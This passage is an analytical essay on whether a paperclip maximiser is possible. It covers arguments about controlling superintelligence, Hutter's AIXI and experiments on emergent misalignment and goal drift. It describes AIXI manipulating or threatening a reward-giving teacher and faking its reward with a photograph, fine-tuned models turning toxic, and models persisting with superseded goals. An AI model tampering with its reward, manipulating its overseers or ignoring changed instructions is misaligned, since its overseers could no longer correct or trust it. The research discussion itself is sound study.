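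The frame problem is more serious, because it would affect any mind. But it affects chess programs too, and they play better than any human. They look at promising moves and estimate how good the resulting positions are, instead of examining 10⁸⁸ games. A program may score a position with a safe king highly, but only because players with safe kings tend to win. So an agent can have many local standards for what deserves attention and still have only one final goal.

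*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* accepts that such shortcuts work, but objects that most apply only to a particular kind of problem. This is a reasonable basis for doubting that a chess program could run a factory, but it doesn't show that a more general set of shortcuts would have to include further final goals.

There are too many possible plans for any agent to be sure of finding the best one by checking them all, but it may still find a very good one. Factory managers face the same endless list of possible obstacles, and they deal with a problem such as termites when they see it.

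The paper also says that language models learn human values along with human knowledge, so a model asked for more paperclips would not suggest making them out of people. But this depends on the model's training data. Even if a company forced a single goal on an AI, the paper considers it "astronomically unlikely" that the AI could become able to exterminate humanity. This judgement is about how capable the AI would be and does not prove that no such agent could exist.

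If the argument were sound, people who picture a paperclip maximiser would have pictured its brilliant plans and left out the search needed to find them. In Worcester's case, we can calculate the work that was left out, and it exactly cancels the gain. But nobody has calculated how much thinking an agent saves by having many final goals, or shown that an agent with one goal could not save as much in some other way.

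### If arbitrary goals can't last, can good ones?

Armstrong (2012) points out in *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence* that if every superintelligence inevitably comes to follow the true morality, its creators can do nothing to prevent this and so can't control it. This is a drawback of one version of the view that no superintelligence could keep an arbitrary goal, which might otherwise be reassuring.

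Some commenters didn't see this as a problem. They argued that people who expect a superintelligence to become moral usually want it to, and that nobody minds being unable to build a good calculator that gives 3 as the answer to 1 + 1. Another commenter replied that the machine might destroy the Earth before it finished becoming moral.

One commenter suggested that a paperclip maximiser could stop improving itself just before it became intelligent enough to lose its goal. It would have to know where that point was, but if it knew, it might keep its goal and still be much more capable than any human.

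Armstrong writes only about morality, but the other arguments have a similar consequence. If an agent can lose track of what "paperclip" means when it learns physics, it should have even more trouble with "happiness" or "justice", which nobody can specify by alloy, shape and size. So if ontological crises rule out a lasting paperclip maximiser, they probably rule out a lasting benevolent agent too. Petersen's argument is different because it favours good goals over bad ones, but he gives it only a 30% chance of being right.

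Some people think that we could never keep a highly capable AI safe, whatever goal we gave it, and compare lastingly safe AI to a perpetual-motion machine. They argue that controlling an AI would require us to detect and correct its harmful effects, but that these would spread throughout the environment and we could track only a few. Some of the effects we missed would happen to help the AI's components survive and multiply. Over time, they argue, these effects would accumulate and make the environment more suitable for machines, which need different conditions from people.

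Nobody could track all of an AI's effects, but control doesn't always require tracking everything. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without tracking a single molecule, because it only has to correct the temperature, which it can measure. To show that safe AI is impossible, these critics would have to show that in every possible design some fatal effect would escape notice until it was too late.

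The case that an AI can't be kept safe can look stronger if safety has to last forever. If an AI had a 0.1% chance of failing each year, it would have about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and almost no chance of lasting a hundred thousand. The same is true of anything with a constant risk of failure, and it doesn't show that the AI couldn't be safe for a very long time.

Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, makes a stronger claim, that controlling a superintelligence is impossible by definition. In simplified form, he argues:

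1. A superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than any human.
2. To control one, some human would have to limit what it can do.
3. Anyone who can limit what a superintelligence does is at least as intelligent as it is.
4. So that human would be both less intelligent than the superintelligence and at least as intelligent, which is a contradiction.

The argument is valid, but the third step doesn't follow from the definition of superintelligence. Rudnick knows that less intelligent things can sometimes control more intelligent ones. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps*, for example, invades an ant's muscles and makes it climb and bite a leaf, where the fungus can spread. He therefore limits the third step to superintelligences and suggests that this kind of control may stop working above some threshold of intelligence, though he admits that nobody knows why it would.

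His main support is a comparison with chess. No human can beat the program AlphaZero in a fair game, and he thinks controlling a superintelligence would be like playing against it with the whole world as the board. But the people who build a machine choose the starting position, and even AlphaZero would struggle against a grandmaster if it started without its queen and both rooks.

Rudnick also considers two ways people might succeed. They could give a machine a goal while it was no more intelligent than they are, and it might keep that goal as it improved. Or a superintelligence might agree to do what they asked. He replies that this control would be "insignificant", because we would want to limit what the machine does for as long as it exists, and also to let its morals develop, since we would not want to live forever under the morals of the ancient Greeks, who accepted slavery. This may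 be a good reason to want more control than these cases provide. But if either case is possible, the third step is false as he states it, so he hasn't shown that control is logically impossible.

The third step resembles a conservation law because it would rule out every method of control, including those nobody has thought of. But Joule's measurements supported conservation of energy. Rudnick avoids the fungus example by limiting his principle to superintelligences, which nobody has observed. Stevin also started from an assumption, but he derived a law from it that anyone could test with weights and a slope.

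## What formal models and working AI systems show

Nobody has built a paperclip maximiser, and trying to build one more capable than its makers would be reckless. But mathematicians have defined ideal agents whose goals we can choose freely, and AI researchers have tested how working systems acquire objectives and whether they keep them.

### Hutter's ideal agent

AIXI is an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed from 2000 onwards. It knows nothing about its world at first. In each cycle it takes an action and then receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule by which it chooses its action in cycle *k*:

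*a*ₖ = arg max(*a*ₖ) ∑(*o*ₖ*r*ₖ) … max(*a*ₘ) ∑(*o*ₘ*r*ₘ) [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] ∑(*q*) 2^(−ℓ(*q*))

The brackets after each "max" and "∑" show what it ranges over. The symbols mean the following:

- *k* is the present cycle and *m* is the last one in the agent's life.
- *a*ₖ, *o*ₖ and *r*ₖ are the action, observation and reward in cycle *k*. The square brackets therefore contain the total reward from now on.
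- *q* is a program that might be running the world. If we feed it the agent's actions, it returns observations and rewards. The last sum includes only programs that return exactly the perceptions in question, including everything the agent has perceived so far. (Hutter writes this condition as *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) = *o*₁*r*₁…*o*ₘ*r*ₘ, where *U* is a universal computer that runs *q*.)
- ℓ(*q*) is the length of the program in bits. Each extra bit halves its weight, 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), so AIXI takes simple explanations more seriously than complicated ones.
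- Each "∑" over perceptions averages over what might happen, and each "max" picks the best action. They alternate because the agent will see the result of one action before it chooses the next. "Arg max" means that the rule returns the best action itself and not its value.

Suppose AIXI has one cycle left and only two programs fit everything it has perceived, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter program gets four times the weight. Under the shorter program, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. Under the longer one, the left button gives 0 and the right button gives 3. The weighted rewards are 4 × 1 = 4 for left and 1 × 3 = 3 for right, so AIXI presses left. If the right button's reward were 5 instead of 3, AIXI would press right.

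The rule works with any reward that a program can compute, and the rest of the formula stays the same. Hutter's example is +1 for winning a game of chess and −1 for losing, but we could instead reward AIXI for each paperclip that a camera counts. Hutter (2003) argues in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. If he is right, and intelligence means learning and planning, then our concept of intelligence does not require any particular objective. The formula is better evidence for this than a mental picture of a machine making paperclips, because anyone can inspect the formula.

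However, no computer can carry out AIXI's rule exactly, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and no general method for finding out what each will eventually return. A computer could calculate approximations that eventually settle on the right answer, but it could not determine when they had done so. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, also constructed a limited version that outperforms any other agent restricted to time *t* and space *l*. It needs computing time of the order of *t* × 2^*l*. If *l* is 1,000 bits, enough to store about 125 letters, 2^*l* is about 10³⁰¹.

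AIXI is also outside the world it models. The programs it considers take its actions as input but don't contain the computation that chooses them, so AIXI can't represent the possibility that somebody will rewrite its rule. Its goal is fixed only by definition, whereas a real machine is a physical object that its makers can edit.

AIXI maximises its reward signal, not the state of the world the signal is supposed to track. If its reward depends on a camera detecting paperclips, it may get more reward by holding a photograph of paperclips in front of the lens. Hutter expects that it might manipulate or threaten a teacher who controls its rewards. He thinks it probably wouldn't tamper with its own reward system if that would shorten its life, but only because a shorter life yields less reward. So an AIXI that filled a warehouse with paperclips would be an epistemic counterpart of a paperclip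 maximiser, since the two would look the same until somebody showed AIXI the photograph.

### Does this sink Armstrong's argument?

Armstrong starts his defence of the orthogonality thesis with AIXI. He claims only that it is the best of the "reward signal maximisers", and adds that we can pair any measurable goal with a signal that rewards progress towards it. But pairing a goal with a signal does not give the agent that goal. A critic could even argue that AIXI counts against the thesis, because every AIXI maximises the total on its reward channel, whatever its makers reward, and the different goals they seemed to give it were only means to that end.

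If this objection is right, AIXI is not an example of an agent that wants paperclips. The objection would also weaken Armstrong's thought experiment about an unlimited agent that designs a machine for our world. An AIXI in that role would design a machine to protect its reward, and that machine might not make paperclips.

But Armstrong also suggests a different ideal agent, a computer outside the universe that uses physics to calculate how the future would go and advises an obedient agent inside. The computer could count the paperclips in that future, so a photograph would not fool it, though it would still need a rule for which arrangements of atoms are paperclips.

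Yudkowsky accepts that a design like AIXI can care only about its own sense data, and that it would be hard to alter it to make it want to create, say, massive diamonds. He replies that the thesis requires only one suitable agent among all possible designs. He says there are formulas for other unlimited agents, "larger than their environments", that would pursue any goal we gave them. Researchers have also described agents that can examine and rewrite themselves without losing their goals. As of early 2017, the latest of these needed computing time that grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they reasoned about. If a statement of *n* symbols takes 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, a statement of ten symbols takes about 10³⁰⁸ steps.

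Armstrong's argument therefore holds without AIXI, but Christiano's doubts about agents with limited resources apply to these formulas too. If Yudkowsky is quoting him correctly, Christiano also thinks there is a significant chance that only some goals can stay stable in a powerful agent with limited resources. For example, an agent that retrains parts of itself may be able to check them only against its sense data. It might then keep wanting a high reward but stop wanting real paperclips.

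### One program, several games

Some working programs also have a replaceable objective. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and others published a much-reduced version of AIXI that runs on an ordinary computer. It replaces the sum over all programs with a prediction method from data compression and samples possible futures instead of examining them all. According to Hutter, the same agent learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without anyone telling it the rules.

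Hutter wrote in 2012 that it would be sensational if one algorithm could learn hundreds of arcade games. By 2015, researchers at DeepMind had one that learned dozens. Their later program AlphaZero used a single algorithm for chess, shogi and Go.

The planning part of the program by Veness and colleagues adds up predicted rewards, so we don't have to infer the program's objective from its behaviour. If we rewarded it for losing at noughts and crosses, it would use the same method to look for ways to lose. So at this level, one method of learning and planning can serve opposite objectives.

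But these games leave out nearly everything that might connect intelligence with particular goals. A program can play Pacman without understanding people, considering its own place in the world or choosing among an endless range of projects. It also can't alter the counter that records its score, so it behaves the same whether it aims for a high reward or for winning. These results are therefore what we would expect whether or not general intelligence requires certain values.

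### Emergent misalignment

Language models are a better test because they can write code, give medical advice and discuss ethics. A company first trains such a model to predict text and then to be helpful and avoid harm. *Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on new examples.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on answers containing code with security holes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then began giving toxic responses to general prompts, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code presented as educational. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect at rates of about 20% for GPT-4o and about 50% for GPT-4.1.

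Other researchers have found the same effect with different models and training data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) lists other causes, including *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to score well on a task without doing what its designers wanted. It also describes models that seem fixed in general tests but still misbehave when a prompt resembles their original training.

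However, the effect is less uniform than the first reports suggested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found that it depended on seemingly minor properties of the data. *Position* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on harmless but unpopular tastes in art and music. An AI judge classed 54 of their 918 coherent answers (5.88%) as misaligned, while another team had reported 4.01% after training on insecure code. So a rate of a few per cent does not show that a model has learned anything malicious from its data.

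Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, could predict much of the effect before any fine-tuning. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training examples in the original model's internal representation. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. Changing only the format of the examples, for instance by turning advice into code, reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Li and colleagues conclude that the models generalise from their training data and have not switched to an evil persona.

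These experiments bear on what is possible as well as on what training tends to produce. Models that can discuss ethics fluently do sometimes give vicious answers, so fluency in discussing ethics does not guarantee good conduct. But none of the experiments showed that a model had a final goal. The researchers asked questions and an AI judge scored the answers, and a model could give one harmful answer in five without trying to achieve anything in particular.

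These results also give critics of the orthogonality thesis some support. In AIXI, we can change the reward and leave everything else alone, but when Betley and colleagues changed how a model wrote code, its answers on other subjects changed too. This suggests that it may be hard to train a model to have one odd goal without changing much else, but it does not show that such a model is impossible.

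There is also evidence that a model's conduct can change while its fluency stays the same. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that very small additions to a model made it misaligned, though its answers remained coherent more than 99% of the time. The researchers extracted a pattern of internal activity from the altered model. Adding this pattern to the normal model caused up to 50% of its answers to be misaligned, and removing it from the altered model removed the misalignment. Coherence is much less than general capability, but if values and ability were inseparable, such changes should be difficult.

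### Keeping to an assigned goal

A paperclip maximiser would also have to keep its goal through a very long series of actions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether language models keep to a goal while managing a simulated share portfolio. They told each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Messages from colleagues and investors then pressed it towards the other goal.

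The researchers measured *goal drift* by comparing each run with one that had no such pressure. A model that put 80% of its budget into the right shares without pressure and 60% with it would score 0.2. Scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 when a short instruction told the models to maximise profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it told them to minimise emissions. Stronger instructions reduced the drift considerably.

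In a harder test, the models had to pursue profits for a while so that they could cut emissions later, and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never invested in the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), though it sometimes failed to sell a few old ones. The researchers found suggestive evidence that models drift mainly because they imitate their own earlier actions, not because the original instruction is far back in the text.

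Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*. All except GPT-4o mini showed practically no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But several continued in the wrong direction when they took over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini after that model had drifted. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted the inherited drift.

Menon and colleagues also changed the instructed goal from profits to emissions halfway through a run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without its reasoning mode and Qwen3-235B consistently kept pursuing profits. They may simply have failed to detect the new instruction, though someone who saw only their trades might have thought they were firmly committed to profit.

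Making as many paperclips as possible also involves keeping count. *Push Your Agent* (2026) tested whether AI agents keep working until they have completed a stated number of items, and found that this is still not trivial for stronger commercial agents when the number is high. But an agent that stops early might have lost the goal, miscounted or run into a limit of the software around it.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that there is no accepted criterion for distinguishing drift from sensible adaptation. An agent that changes its priorities after receiving new intelligence may be serving its original goal better than before.

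These studies show that a model can pursue an arbitrary assignment steadily for the length of a task, but not that the assignment is its final goal. A model that maximises profits because it was instructed to is like a person whom aliens pay to make paperclips. Its final goal, if it has one, may be to follow instructions, and it might drop profits as soon as somebody told it to. Arike and colleagues say they tested only goals given in prompts, not goals acquired in training. The failures are also weak evidence about what is possible, since they vary between models and newer models mostly do better.

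### Are capable models a hot mess?

Even a model with no instructions to follow might make mistakes that reveal an aim of its own. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail consistently, as they would if they were pursuing the wrong goal, or at random. They generally gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

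error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers differ from one another. A model that always chooses the same wrong option has only bias. The researchers use *error-incoherence* to mean the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if all the mistakes are consistent and 1 if none are.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, among other tasks. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. This was true even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate.

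The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions their errors were at least as incoherent, but this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, meaning that their aim improved faster than their ability to move reliably towards the target.

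Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But error-incoherence is a share of the error, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. Here is an illustration with invented numbers:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 50% |
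| Large model | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 80% |

The large model is more "incoherent", yet its answers vary less than the small model's. Designers can also reduce variance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's attempts at a question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts. They point out that averaging is often impractical for actions in the world, because an agent can't undo them and try again.

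The experiments also measure how well models do tasks with known right answers, not what goals they have. Hägele and colleagues think there was little wrong with the training objectives for these tasks. They expect that if designers trained a model towards a badly chosen objective, the resulting bias would come to dominate as the other errors shrank. This would apply to a company that accidentally trained a model to make paperclips.

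The paper also argues that systems which optimise a fixed objective have "measure zero" among all systems that change over time, so one picked at random would almost certainly not be an optimiser. This is a reason to expect that training an optimiser takes effort, but it doesn't show that one can't exist. The fractions between 0 and 1 also have measure zero among all the numbers in that range, yet we can write down as many as we like. The paper's results therefore describe how models tend to fail and leave open whether a coherent agent with an odd goal is possible.

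### What would settle the question

A proof that a highly capable paperclip maximiser is impossible would need assumptions that fit real agents, which have limited time and memory, learn about the world as they go, and are part of it. It would have to show that no such agent can perform above a certain level across a wide range of tasks unless it has final goals of a particular kind.

A theorem along the lines of *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* might describe how values help an agent decide what to learn, but it would have to show that having only one final goal is a large disadvantage.

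Experiments could also support the view that the paperclip maximiser is an illusion. Researchers could train many systems towards different final goals, using different data and designs, and see whether the systems' goals became more alike as the systems became more capable. They would have to vary the training deliberately, because today's language models learn from much the same human writing and companies train them to behave in similar ways.

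In research on emergent misalignment, Anna Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different harmful datasets ended up with nearly the same internal "misalignment direction". Li and colleagues confirmed this for datasets in similar formats. In one model, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. But the directions from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04, which is practically zero. The apparently general convergence depended on a feature that the first datasets shared.

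Researchers would also have to distinguish final goals from means. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defines a convergent *instrumental* goal as one that is rational to pursue for most final goals. Even if every system in the experiment started collecting money and computers, they might do so for different final goals. If their final goals did converge, that would still need an explanation. Without one, we could not tell whether capable agents must share those goals or whether the experiment had missed the exceptions, just as checking Pólya's conjecture up to a million missed its counterexamples.

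The best evidence *against* an illusion would be a system with an odd final goal that stayed the same while its general ability grew. To show this, researchers would need to find that:

- the system pursues the goal when no instruction mentions it, and still does so after it has learned a great deal about other subjects
- it does about as well on a wide range of tasks as a twin that they trained in the same way towards an ordinary goal
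- it pursues the goal itself when the goal and the reward come apart, for instance by making paperclips instead of photographing them
- they can identify what represents the goal inside the system, and by changing it can redirect the system without making it less capable.

We would need the last two findings because behaviour alone can mislead us about goals, as it did when models kept buying profitable shares after their instructions had changed.

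One such system would prove that an agent at its own level of capability is possible, but it wouldn't prove that a much more capable one is. Researchers could safely repeat the experiment only with systems they could still control, so they would have to extrapolate to more capable ones. If the odd systems kept up with their twins at every level tested, it would become hard to believe that they must eventually fall behind. If they fell further behind at each level, whatever the researchers tried, critics of the orthogonality thesis would have a measured gap to explain.
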